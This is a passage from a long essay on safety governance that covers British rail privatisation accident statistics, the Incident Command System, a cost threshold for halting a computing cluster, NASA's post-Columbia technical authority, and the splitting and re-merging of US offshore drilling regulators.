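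The prosecutions ended much as one would expect from Thompson's problem of many hands. In 2005 Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty to health and safety charges, and a jury convicted Network Rail, which had taken over Railtrack and inherited its charge. But Railway Gazette reports that the court cleared all five individual defendants, three Network Rail managers and two Balfour Beatty employees. Balfour Beatty's £10 million fine was later reduced to £7.5 million.

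#### What the accident figures show

The Hatfield derailment is a strong argument against separating track ownership from maintenance. Evans instead examined whether the divided railway had more accidents than British Rail would have had.

British Rail had been getting safer for decades. Evans fitted a curve to its accidents per train-kilometre from 1967 until privatisation, assuming that the rate fell by the same percentage each year. For fatal collisions and derailments, that percentage was 5. He then extended the curve for nine or ten years after privatisation, depending on the type of accident, and compared the number of accidents it predicted with the number that happened.

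| Type of accident after privatisation | Expected | Actual | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 | 5.0 |
| Fatal accidents to individuals, such as people struck by trains | 319 | 209 | −110 | 26 |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 | 11.4 |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 | −231 | 55 |

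All four numbers were lower than expected. As a rule of thumb, a difference must be about twice its standard error before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The falls in accidents to individuals and in significant train accidents easily pass that test, but the other two do not.

Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, considers the figures strong evidence that privatisation did not make the railway more dangerous, though he does not claim that it made the railway safer. The evidence is persuasive for the common accidents but less so for accidents like Hatfield. For those, the difference of −1.8 has a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could be an increase of up to about eight fatal accidents in ten years. These accidents killed 59 people, compared with an expected total of about 40. The 1999 collision at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people, and Evans saw no specific link between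 its severity and privatisation.

Evans also studied Japan, which privatised its national railway in 1987. Over the next twenty years it had 331 train accidents, compared with the 452 he expected from the earlier trend, though chance could explain the difference. Japan is a weaker test of divided accountability because it did not separate the track from the trains as Britain did.

### How the inquiry and the figures can both be right

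The journalist Christian Wolmar argued from detailed accounts of Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield that neither crash would have happened under British Rail. Evans accepted that this was plausible, though impossible to prove, but replied that other accidents might have happened instead. The crashes that a new arrangement prevents can't be identified, so people hear only about the ones it causes.

Suppose that splitting up a railway causes three crashes because contractors and owners misunderstand one another, but prevents four because new managers examine old habits more closely. Inquiries into the three crashes will correctly find that the split caused them, and the accident figures will correctly show one crash fewer than before. An official who wants to prevent another crash like Hatfield should read the inquiries, because they describe the misunderstandings that need to be fixed. An official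 deciding whether to reunite the railway also needs the accident figures.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the split, however, because Britain also enlarged the railway's safety regulator, from about 35 staff in the 1980s to 70 in 1994 and 200 by 2006. Evans therefore compares a unified railway that mostly regulated itself with a divided one that had a much stronger central regulator. In the terms used for the institute's cluster, the divided railway was closer to a federated arrangement than to peers bound only by contract.

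The railway's productivity and equipment also changed. Smith (2004), in *Are Britain's railways costing too much?*, found that productivity after Hatfield was lower than at any time in the previous four decades, and thought an excessive focus on safety might be part of the reason. After Ladbroke Grove, new equipment that stops trains at red signals became more widespread, and a unified railway could have installed it too. Drivers passing red signals had caused about four fatal accidents a decade until then, but had caused no more by the time of the OECD report.

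Bringing maintenance closer to the owner did not remove the danger. In February 2007 a train derailed at Grayrigg in Cumbria because of faulty points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another. Network Rail was by then responsible for maintaining the track it owned. Railnews (2007) quotes a report that blamed deficiencies in inspection and maintenance. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that official investigators also found that staff had missed an inspection and that Network Rail did not fully understand how to design, inspect and maintain parts of its points.

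Britain is reuniting its railway under a public body, Great British Railways, which is meant to manage both track and passenger trains. The rail union RMT's *ORR, RAIB, RSSB Annual Health and Safety Reports 2024/25* summarises a warning from Richard Hines, the chief inspector of railways, who did not want safety to slip down the agenda, or gaps to emerge, while the industry prepared for the change. The hospital mergers suggest he was right to worry about the changeover separately from the arrangement that follows it.

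### Why a simple before-and-after count will mislead

Reunification might look like an opportunity to run Evans's comparison in reverse. But fatal train accidents have become so rare that it could take decades to give an answer. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, estimated the average at 0.17 a year in 2019. If such accidents happen independently, the first five years of a reunited railway might go as follows:

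| True effect of reunification on risk | Chance of no fatal accident in five years | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| Halved | 65% | 7% |
| Unchanged | 43% | 21% |
| Doubled | 18% | 51% |

The *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, records two fatal train accidents in five years, after 13 years with none. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch was also in the early stages of investigating a collision on the Midland Main Line when it released its latest annual report, according to Railway-News' *RAIB publishes 2025 annual report*. A cluster like this deserves investigation, but it is weak evidence about how to organise a railway. Even if the risk had not changed, there would be a one-in-five chance of two or more fatal accidents in five years, and if it had doubled, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of none.

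Counting smaller incidents gives researchers more data, but the counts also depend on how many incidents people notice. Suppose a central security unit reduces an institute's break-ins from ten a year to eight, and raises the share that anyone notices from 50 to 80 per cent. Recorded break-ins would rise from five a year to 6.4, even though the institute had become safer. If central units do notice more, the university study could understate their benefit.

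Changes in reporting rules can outweigh any real effect of central control on incident counts. American agencies reported 77,183 incidents in 2015 and 30,899 in 2016, a fall of 60 per cent, after the government stopped requiring them to report incidents that had no impact on their operations. An agency that centralised its security that year could have wrongly credited centralisation for the fall. In January 2001, an MP asked British ministers for average rates of death and serious injury on the railways before and after privatisation. The minister answered that producing them would cost too much, and also referred to changes in how the industry reported accidents (Hansard, 2001). Evans relied mainly on fatal accidents, partly because people record deaths more consistently.

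Differences between the organisations that centralise and those that don't can also bias the comparison. If well-run organisations are more likely to centralise, central control will look better than it is. If organisations centralise after a bad breach, it will look worse, because the centralised group will include the most troubled ones. Liu and colleagues reduced the second bias by relating breaches to conditions the year before. That does not address the first bias, since good managers were presumably good then too.

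These difficulties help explain why there is so little evidence. The OECD report describes a search by Egan and colleagues for studies of how privatisation affected health and safety in any industry in developed countries since 1945. They found 13,532 possible studies, of which they could use 11. They concluded that much of the debate had taken place in "an empirical void".

### A comparison that could give a clearer answer

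A government that wanted to place the security of 200 public bodies under one central unit could not move them all at once, so it could draw lots to decide which bodies move in each of the next four years. Those still waiting would serve as the comparison group, as the later mergers did for Clement. The lottery would make the timing random, whereas Clement had to assume that the timing of mergers was effectively random and could not test this.

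The government would need to keep the same reporting rules throughout and have someone independent of both the bodies and the central unit collect the results. That person could also run identical, unannounced test attacks on every body and record how many its staff noticed and how quickly they responded. Because the tester would know the number of attacks, a body that detected more of them would not appear to have suffered more. Britain's vulnerability scans could provide another measure, because they check thousands of bodies for the same weaknesses regardless of what each one reports.

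Researchers would also need far fewer observations if they used test attacks. If 3 per cent of bodies have a serious breach each year and central control halves that, researchers would need about 1,500 yearly observations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If central control raises the share of test attacks that staff notice from 50 to 70 per cent, testing about 90 bodies in each group once would be enough.

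Researchers should follow the bodies for several years and report the first year after each move separately, so that the disruption of moving does not hide a later benefit. The lottery would have to end with some bodies still waiting to move, or there would be no comparison group. It would also test only the central unit that the government had set up. If a third of that unit's posts were vacant, a disappointing result would reflect the vacancies more than central control.

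## Who should be in command during an incident?

An arrangement that keeps a shared system safe over several years may still work badly during the few hours of an incident. The institute's three research groups can normally spend a month arguing about log collection, and the argument may be worth having because each group knows things about its own work that the others don't. But if an intruder is copying files, every hour spent arguing gives the intruder time to copy more. The groups may therefore want to share authority most of the time and hand it to one person during an incident.

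It can also be sensible to centralise routine decisions but distribute them during an incident. A head of computing who makes every decision during the week may be asleep when the alert arrives, and the people who can see the problem then have to act without her. Perrow doubted that a system could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Emergency services attempt this by putting one person in command of the whole response and leaving many detailed decisions to the people doing the work.

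### The Incident Command System

According to Increment's *Embrace your inner incident commander*, the agencies fighting California's wildfires in 1970 planned separately, used different terms for the same things and kept information to themselves. Fire engines from different departments passed each other, each heading to a fire closer to the other department. Chang (2015), in *An Analysis of the Incident Command System*, adds that nobody coordinated priorities among the tasks and the available resources. The agencies set up a joint programme, FIRESCOPE, which in 1974 produced the Incident Command System, a set of rules for building a temporary organisation at the scene of an emergency.

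The institute could use the same rules on Saturday night. The on-call engineer is the first qualified person to respond, so she would become the incident commander, the one person who directs the response during the incident. In Moore's *Managing Disaster* (2006), a single commander is responsible for identifying and achieving all the strategic goals. The head of computing would still be accountable for the break-in.

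At first the engineer does everything herself. If the incident grows, she delegates work to the functions that AIHA's *Taking Command of Emergency Response* lists alongside command, filling only the posts she needs. Operations closes accounts and isolates machines. Planning works out where the intruder has been and what to do next. Logistics finds spare equipment and people for the next shift, while administration and finance tracks the costs. Each person reports to one supervisor, so a technician from the language group who joins operations takes orders from the head of operations, not the head of the language group.

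The system also limits how many people report to one supervisor, with a usual guideline of about five and a range of three to seven. With five at every level, a commander can direct 155 people through three layers (5 + 25 + 125), though only five report directly to the commander. Chang interviewed people who had used the system and found that they also adjusted the number to the complexity of the disaster.

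By Sunday morning the engineer needs sleep, so she has to transfer command. She briefs her replacement on the situation, the plan and who is doing what, and then tells everyone when the change takes effect. A more senior person who arrives takes command only after hearing the briefing and saying that they are taking over. Until then the engineer remains in command, even if the new arrival is the institute's director.

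Appointing a single commander is harder when several organisations have legal duties at the same incident. Suppose an intruder gets into the network that the university and the hospital share. The university wants to disconnect everything, but the hospital needs its scanners for emergency patients. Neither can lawfully hand its duties to the other. Under unified command, a representative of each joins a small command group. The group agrees on one set of objectives, such as keeping emergency scans running and the intruder away from patient records, and one plan for achieving them. Each organisation keeps its legal authority, and staff from both work to the same plan.

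Mississippi and the federal government used unified command after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. *Unified Command and the State-Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina in Mississippi* describes it as a success and gives four tests for who should belong to the command group: authority, being in the same place, parity and a common understanding. The responders also extended joint decisions down the chain of command, so state and federal staff worked together at every level, but the roles of two senior federal officials remained unresolved. Unified command depends on agreement, so if the university and the hospital cannot agree, nobody in the group can overrule the others.

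### Strict rules and local judgement

The system gives its users a good deal of freedom, though it looks rigid on paper. Chang analysed two official documents and three training courses, then conducted 28 interviews, and found that the system combined a fixed hierarchy with many features that let responders adapt. He also describes a 2001 study of a fire department by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, who concluded that the department's hierarchy was flexible and reliable in complex situations because it could be adjusted. Commanders could add or drop posts as a fire changed. Crews could improvise within the commander's objectives, and the strict reporting lines helped everyone else learn what they had done.

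Local judgement has a larger role on an aircraft carrier. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed two American carriers through training and across the Pacific to study high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous and complicated work with very few serious failures. Officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and a superior settled the matter by direct order only in a rare impasse. The researchers had expected constant formal orders, given the Navy's steep hierarchy. During flight operations, people changed roles as circumstances changed, and authority could move with the task.

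Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck had the right and the duty to suspend flight operations immediately if he saw danger, without asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticise his judgement, but they would not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Events on the deck moved too quickly for anyone to send a warning up the chain of command and wait for an answer.

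The sailors also watched one another's work. Before each landing, crews set four engines to match the weight and speed of the aircraft, and up to a dozen people might listen as the settings were repeated over the ship's communication lines. Experienced staff estimated that the whole American fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years. Rochlin and colleagues put the error rate at about one in a million.

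Researchers studied carriers because carriers seemed to perform well, and they had no comparable ships on which sailors lacked the right to stop flight deck operations. Roberts later cautioned in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the units in this early research did not necessarily represent the whole of their organisations. Training may explain much of the result. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. Teaching staff to recognise a danger would take an institute much longer than giving them the right to stop work.

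### Responders who have never met

In 2004 the Department of Homeland Security asked emergency responders at every level of American government to use the Incident Command System. Chang explains that states and local authorities had to adopt it to receive federal preparedness money. As a result, many organisations that had never fought a fire together began using it. *The evolution of shortcomings in Incident Command System* notes that the system began as one part of a wider arrangement for coordinating agencies, and that the later national version simplified it in several key areas.

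StatPearls, a medical reference work, describes the Incident Command System as easily scalable to an event of any size. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS*, Buck, Trainor and Aguirre (2006) examined nine disasters in which federal search-and-rescue teams had taken part. They found the system useful for a range of emergency tasks, but it worked best when responders already formed a community and the work was routine to them. They expected the government's attempt to use it as a comprehensive principle for all disaster management to fall short.

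Donald Moynihan, a scholar of public administration, reached a similar view from a more sympathetic starting point. In the IBM Center for the Business of Government's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, he called the system a "hierarchical network" because it places a chain of command over organisations that otherwise depend on their relationships with one another. He credited it with remarkable success when used appropriately. According to a summary of his later research by Nowell and three colleagues (2018), he found that responders often shared authority despite the system's emphasis on a single commander, and that how well they coped depended strongly on trust and on whether they had worked together before. He also found that coordination became harder as the network grew larger and more varied, and that it was often difficult to bring new members into the system.

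Nobody in the United States has the legal authority to order every public agency, company, charity and volunteer group at a major disaster to cooperate. A commander can put them all on an organisation chart, but a charity may still leave. People are more likely to follow a commander who can't compel them if they have worked together before.

Nowell and her colleagues asked 25 of the most experienced American wildfire commanders what an effective response network would look like. The commanders described a closely connected core surrounded by organisations with fewer links, neither tightly controlled from one point nor connected everywhere. Although central command is their job, they did not want everything to pass through the commander. This is evidence of what experts believe, and the study did not test whether fires went better under such a network.

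*Adapting the Incident Command Model for Knowledge-Based Crises*, from the IBM Center for the Business of Government, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, tried the standard model and then revised it substantially, because during a crisis the CDC has to produce authoritative knowledge as well as direct people. Security incidents often begin with the same need. The engineer can order the language group to disconnect its machines, but someone still has to find out whether the strange traffic comes from an intruder, so she may need to leave a few people free to investigate without a fixed plan.

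The easiest way for the university and the hospital to prepare is probably to rehearse an incident together, with the people who would answer the telephone at night. They could discover in an afternoon that they disagree about disconnecting the scanners, and settle it before patients are waiting.

### Command inside a technology company

Many software engineers already work under a version of the fire service's system, though Duffy, writing about its history in 2026, thinks most of them don't know where it came from. He points to Google's 2016 book on keeping its services reliable, which included a chapter on managing incidents. The system also reached software more directly through Brent Chapman, who gave the talk *Incident Command for IT* and had been a search-and-rescue pilot and incident commander before he worked at Google. He persuaded Google's senior managers to standardise how they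 handled incidents, and created the system the company then used throughout.

A technology company has an advantage over the agencies responding to a hurricane, because everyone has the same employer and the chief executive can give the commander real authority. For that authority to be useful, the commander has to outrank managers until the incident ends. Suppose the commander has told a database engineer to keep a service offline while others look for damage, and a vice-president joins the call and tells the engineer to restore it. The engineer now has two supervisors, which the system is meant to prevent. If the vice-president knows something important about a customer, she should tell the commander. If she thinks he is doing a bad job, she can replace him openly, but she should not direct his staff while he remains in charge.

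The rule matters most when repairs can interfere with one another. During OpenAI's December 2024 outage, engineers tried three fixes at once. Someone has to know about every fix under way, or one team may undo another's work.

An incident commander also has no authority outside their own company. In July 2024, even an excellent commander at CrowdStrike could have given orders only to the company's own engineers, not to the thousands of customers whose machines had crashed.

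### When should somebody stop the system?

The engineer's hardest decision on Saturday night comes before any of this organisation is in place. She has to decide whether to stop the cluster over an alert that may be false, or let it run and risk ignoring a real one.

- A false stop wastes computing time, destroys work that nobody has saved, delays projects and annoys the users, who may trust the next alert less. On some systems the stop itself can hurt people.
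- A late stop gives the intruder more time to steal data, damage files and reach other machines. Recovery then takes longer, and people outside the institute may suffer too.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false stop and L the cost of a late one. If the danger is real, the cluster will have to stop sooner or later, so L counts only the extra harm done in the meantime. Stopping now is a mistake only if there is no danger, so the expected cost of that mistake is (1 − p)·F. Carrying on is a mistake only if there is danger, and its expected cost is p·L. The engineer should stop when

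p·L > (1 − p)·F.

Adding p·F to both sides gives p·(F + L) > F, and therefore

p > F / (F + L).

Anyone who can stop the system should do so when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of a false stop divided by the combined cost of a false stop and a late one. If a false stop costs £10,000 and a late one £190,000, the threshold is 10,000 / 200,000, or 5 per cent. At a probability of 10 per cent, the expected cost is £9,000 for stopping and £19,000 for carrying on, so the system should be stopped even though the alert is probably false.

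When the probability of danger is exactly 5 per cent, 19 out of 20 stops would be false, but each would still be reasonable. This is why the Navy's refusal to penalise a mistaken sailor matters. If the engineer expects the same reprimand for a false stop as for a late one, her own F and L are equal, and she will wait until the danger is more likely than not.

The threshold also changes when the person deciding bears a larger share of one harm than of the other. Suppose the stop would harm only the climate group's simulation, while an intruder would harm all three groups equally.

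| Who decides | Cost of a false stop to them | Cost of a late stop to them | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute as a whole | £10,000 | £190,000 | 5% |
| The climate group | £10,000 | £63,333 | 14% |
| A team that bears only the cost of stopping | £10,000 | £0 | 100% |
| A security unit that bears only the cost of late stops | £0 | £190,000 | 0% |

At a probability of 10 per cent, the climate group would carry on even though the institute would want it to stop. A team that bears only the losses from stopping would never gain by stopping, however strong the evidence. This is the free-riding problem again, in a decision that may take seconds. A security unit with the opposite incentive would stop the cluster at the slightest suspicion, so giving it sole authority to halt the cluster would lead to unnecessary stops instead of late ones.

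The group that decides need not bear the full cost of either error, as long as it bears the same share of both. If the institute repaid the climate group two-thirds of its losses from a false stop, the group would lose £3,333 from a false stop and £63,333 from failing to stop when it should, and its threshold for stopping would fall to 5 per cent. A central budget for interrupted work could therefore improve the decision without taking it away from the group.

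Reducing the cost of a stop also helps. If the engineer could contain the intruder just as well by disabling one account, at a cost of £1,000, the threshold would drop to about 0.5 per cent. Saving the nine-day simulation every hour would have a similar effect, because an interruption would then destroy at most an hour's work.

She may also have time to check first. If ten minutes would settle the matter, and an intruder could do only £2,000 of extra harm in that time, she should check unless she is already more than 83 per cent sure there is an intruder (10,000 / 12,000). If the intruder could do the full £190,000 of harm in those ten minutes, the threshold is 5 per cent again, and she has no time to telephone the head of the climate group either. Where harm spreads fastest, the people closest to the system should therefore have the authority to halt it.

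The calculation is different for a system that people need to stay safe. If wrongly shutting down an emergency-call network would do £500,000 of harm, and leaving a fault in place would do £190,000, the threshold for shutting it down is 72 per cent. "When in doubt, stop" would be a dangerous instruction for the network's operators. They would do better to isolate the faulty part or switch to a backup.

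Giving everyone halt authority means that the most easily alarmed person may end up making the decision. If 30 people each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly stopping the cluster in a given month, the chance of at least one false stop is 26 per cent. Requiring two people to agree would make false stops less likely, but it would also delay necessary ones. Training and triggers that the groups agree in advance are better remedies, since nobody can reliably tell a 4 per cent danger from a 6 per cent one in the middle of the night. For example, the groups could agree that a leaked key in use from an unfamiliar address always justifies closing the account.

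One person's alarm may justify stopping the cluster, but the incident commander should decide whether to restart it, after she has heard from all three groups. A single person can rarely show that the whole cluster is safe. The climate group, for example, may see nothing wrong on its own machines while the intruder is still on the protein group's.

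## Should the unit that runs a system also check it?

The head of computing answers for break-ins, the cluster's costs and the hours it is out of use. The main advantage of a single owner is that she can weigh all three, but nobody outside her unit sees how she does it. If she restarts the cluster on Sunday night without examining the protein group's machines, the three groups can work on Monday morning, and only her own staff know what risk she took. Microsoft made a similar choice when it stopped replacing its signing keys after an outage.

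Even a conscientious owner may put avoiding delays ahead of safety, because people complain about a delay at once, whereas a disaster is unlikely and may happen after she has changed jobs. If skipping a check carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each time, and she skips it six times a year for three years, there is a 98 per cent chance that nothing will go wrong. She will then leave believing that the check was a waste of time, and her successor will probably skip it too.

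### How the shuttle programme came to excuse itself

When the space shuttle Columbia took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the damage, but managers refused. On 1 February the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) attributes the accident as much to NASA's organisation and culture as to the foam.

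The shuttle programme kept a list of 5,396 hazards, of which 4,222 could destroy the shuttle and its crew. It had granted waivers for 3,233 of those 4,222, which allowed the shuttle to fly with parts that nobody could redesign or replace. Every spacecraft has such parts, so a waiver was not necessarily a mistake. But more than 36 per cent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years, and the managers who granted them also had to keep the shuttle on schedule and within its budget.

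Thousands of small risks add up. If each waiver had added one in a million to the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight, all of them together would have added about 0.3 per cent. Over 100 flights, that is a 28 per cent chance of at least one loss. The board found that nobody in the programme's management was responsible for calculating such a total.

After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission asked NASA to create a headquarters safety office that would be independent of the programmes and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give it that authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 1990 Congress's auditors recommended funding them centrally, but NASA did not do so.

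The existing separation then shrank. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recounts, NASA moved the shuttle's management from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center in Houston in 1996. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that NASA had used this structure before Challenger, and resigned. That year NASA also handed many of its inspections to a contractor. The programme's budget lost about 40 per cent of its purchasing power over a decade, and its headquarters staff fell from 120 to 12.

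By 2003 the shuttle programme was paying NASA's centres for safety services, so the staff who provided them depended on the programme for their jobs. One official at Johnson Space Center ran the shuttle safety division, advised the programme manager on safety, and led a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work.

During Columbia's flight, managers expected the engineers to prove that the foam had endangered the shuttle, which the engineers could not do without the photographs. Safety staff attended the main meetings but said very little. The manager who chaired the mission's leading committee was also due to manage launch preparations for the next flight, which a long investigation of the foam could have delayed. Independent safety staff would have had less to lose by speaking up, though they might have kept quiet too, since years of safe flights had persuaded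 almost everyone that foam was a maintenance problem.

### What the board asked for and what NASA built

The board wanted the programme to keep running the shuttle but no longer control its own engineering rules. Warwick of FlightGlobal quoted Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." A new technical authority would set the engineering standards and be the only body able to waive them. It would also analyse hazards across the whole shuttle, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide what counted as an anomaly. That last power matters because a manager who can classify a foam strike as routine can prevent anyone from investigating it. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

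NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, called this one of the board's most difficult organisational recommendations, according to SpaceNews. The Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which monitored NASA's response, found in January 2004 that the authority was still at the planning stage. That summer O'Keefe put a retired admiral, Walter Cantrell, in charge of it. Cantrell had briefed the board on how the Navy kept its submarines safe. According to SpaceRef, the task group later concluded that NASA had met the intent of the recommendation because the new authority sat in the chief engineer's office, outside the programme's chain of command.

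NASA changed the arrangement under its next administrator. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes how senior officials delegate three kinds of authority (engineering, safety, and health and medicine) to people throughout the agency. NASA (2013) explains that these people approve waivers of the requirements they own and that programmes do not fund them, and sums up the principle as "projects don't check their own work". A safety lead paid by a project can help with the process but can't hold the authority. The programme manager is still ultimately responsible for safety, according to NASA's *General FAQs*.

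The later version is less separate than the one the board had in mind. At the Ames Research Center in California, for example, NASA delegates the engineering authority to the centre's director. Engineers there can report a problem without going through the project's managers, which is a real gain. But the director presumably also wants programmes to keep sending work to the centre, and so faces some of the same pressures as a programme manager.

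In 2017 NASA began an internal review of whether it was still meeting the board's intent. The review's scope included the amount and source of the technical authorities' funding, according to NASA (2018). Senior managers accepted a set of recommendations in April 2018, and NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* records that they met that September to approve a plan for carrying them out. The review shows that NASA was still considering the question, though it was reviewing its own system of checks.

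The shuttle's later record cannot show whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing another crew before it retired in 2011. But NASA had lost two crews in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a 68 per cent chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved.

### One offshore regulator, then three, then two

American governments have reorganised the regulation of offshore drilling three times since 1982, first for efficiency, then for independence, and then for efficiency again. The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after congressional hearings about inefficiency. The service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue, and enforced safety rules on the rigs.

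A month after the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the Minerals Management Service to be split up. The Interior Department's *Salazar Divides MMS's Three Conflicting Missions* (2010) quotes him as saying that enforcement, energy development and revenue collection had to be separate. Revenue collection moved to its own office in October 2010. A year later the rest became the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. In July 2026 the department merged the two bureaus into the Marine Minerals Administration.

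| Period | Leasing | Safety | Revenue | Lowest official in charge of both leasing and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 to 2010 | Minerals Management Service | Minerals Management Service | Minerals Management Service | The service's director |
| October 2011 to July 2026 | Leasing bureau | Safety bureau | Separate office | An assistant secretary |
| Since July 2026 | Marine Minerals Administration | Marine Minerals Administration | Separate office | The administration's director |

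The last column suggests that the division was more modest than it sounded. *Salazar moves revenue duties out of MMS; details restructuring*, from Oil & Gas Journal, notes that one assistant secretary supervised both new bureaus. Disputes between them therefore had to go one level higher than before, which made them harder to settle quietly, but the same person was still responsible for both drilling and safety.

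The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order that merged the bureaus, says that the two bureaus had duplicate executives, administrators and computer systems, had to spend more effort on coordination, and could not easily share staff. The order does not estimate how much money this cost. Rigzone's *DOI Plans to Merge BSEE, BOEM* reports a similar complaint from the industry. Erik Milito, president of the National Ocean Industries Association, said that two overlapping agencies administering the same law could cause delays and inconsistencies.

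It is harder to say whether the division made drilling safer, because any improvement could have come from other changes made by the government. It tightened the rules for controlling wells and for blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. It also expanded inspections and required outside verification. Disasters as large as Deepwater Horizon are also so rare that their absence since 2010 is weak evidence for any of the reforms.

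The Interior Department defends the merger by arguing that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operations, not the old service's organisation. This is a fair reply to the claim that the service caused the explosion, but it does not show that the service's organisation was harmless. A safety regulator's job is to catch companies' mistakes, and conflicting duties could have made the service worse at that job. The department accepts part of this argument, since it has kept revenue collection separate to avoid conflicts of interest.

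Leasing can also conflict with safety. A new law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska over the coming decades (Schuler, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*). The merged agency's acting director is also acting director of the leasing bureau (Mondaq, 2026, *Establishment Of The Marine Minerals Administration*). Democrats and environmentalists objected that the merger undid key reforms (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*), and lawmakers called for an investigation (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*).

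The order leaves every safety regulation in force and gives the director nine months to establish clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. The merger may lose little of what the division achieved if inspectors can appeal to someone outside the agency. If the director always has the final say, the merger will restore much of the arrangement that Salazar broke up.

### The Navy office that does nearly everything

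The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, Naval Reactors, seems to contradict all this. One office is responsible for researching, designing, building, testing and maintaining the reactors in the Navy's ships and submarines, training their crews and disposing of the waste. It also inspects the crews and sets the limits within which they must operate. By 2003 the Navy had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. Given that record, the true accident rate is very probably below one in 1,800 reactor-years.

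The office can combine so many jobs partly because, unlike the shuttle programme, it does not run its system from day to day. The fleet runs the ships. The people who can relax the limits on a submarine's reactor are not the ones who have to get it to sea by Friday. The board therefore treated Naval Reactors as an example of separating safety rules from schedules, which it thought was crucial. The office still has a conflict, because it has to weigh the cost of a reactor against its safety.

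Three conditions seem to help it do so.

- The director serves for at least eight years, long enough to outlast a president who wants quicker results. A long term is less help in learning from rare disasters. If the head of computing skipped her check for eight years instead of three, there would still be a 95 per cent chance that nothing went wrong.
- The staff know enough to judge what contractors tell them. Senior people rotate between headquarters and the field, and the office records the reason for every technical requirement, so that a newcomer does not drop one because it looks pointless.
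- The managers of individual ships do not control the money for reactor safety, so they cannot cut it to meet a deadline.

The office's leaders also encourage minority opinions, and when nobody offers one, managers have to do the critical examination themselves. Contractors write their technical recommendations without guidance from headquarters, which gives the office a second opinion from inside its own programme.

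Copying all of this would be hard. Naval Reactors has looked after one kind of technology for one customer since the 1950s, while a computing cluster may be unrecognisable after five years. NASA borrowed the idea of a technical authority but did not give its head an eight-year term. The board also chose its examples because they had done well, as the Augustine-Mies panel did when it studied the same office.

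The Navy does not rely on this model for everything. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963, the Navy set up a programme called SUBSAFE to prevent flooding and other non-nuclear accidents. A separate organisation verifies that submarines meet SUBSAFE's requirements, and a programme manager needs approval from both the technical authority and the verifiers to change a requirement.

### Separate money and a separate route to the top

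These cases do not count against having one owner for operation and incident response. The board left the shuttle programme in charge of flying the shuttle, and NASA's programme managers stayed responsible for safety. The board wanted to remove the programme's power to exempt itself from the rules. In the institute, the head of computing could keep control of the machines, the staff, the on-call rota and the right to stop the cluster. People who neither run the cluster nor depend on her for their budget would then check the exceptions she makes and the tests she says she has done.

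The institute's director should fund the reviewer, ideally for several years at a time. If the head of computing pays for the reviews, she can influence them without threatening anyone, because a reviewer who wants to be hired again will know which findings are unwelcome. Having no reviewer is worse still, as at Y-12, where federal officials left contractors to monitor themselves.

The checker also needs to be able to reach the director without the head of computing's permission, but probably should not have the last word. A checker who answers for break-ins but not for lost work has reason to refuse every exception, while the director answers for both. If the head of computing wants to run old software for another six months and the checker objects, the director can hear them both and decide. He may well accept the risk, but he will understand the trade-off and be accountable for the decision.

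The Columbia board wanted a stronger check, an independent body with the sole power to grant waivers. In 2002 a task force had similarly suggested giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch, so that it could stop any launch. The board thought the three keys an imperfect solution but agreed that an independent body should be able to halt launch preparations. This power makes sense for a spacecraft, where a mistake can kill the crew and a delay usually costs only money. It would be riskier for an emergency-call network, where blocking an urgent repair could also do harm.

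Adding a checker can also make it less clear who is accountable. Before each shuttle flight, all the responsible officials signed a certificate of readiness, and the board thought that so many signatures in effect left nobody accountable. The remedy is to have people sign for different things. The checker could sign for whether an exception was acceptable, and the head of computing could sign for whether the cluster was fit to run.

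### Can an outsider know enough?

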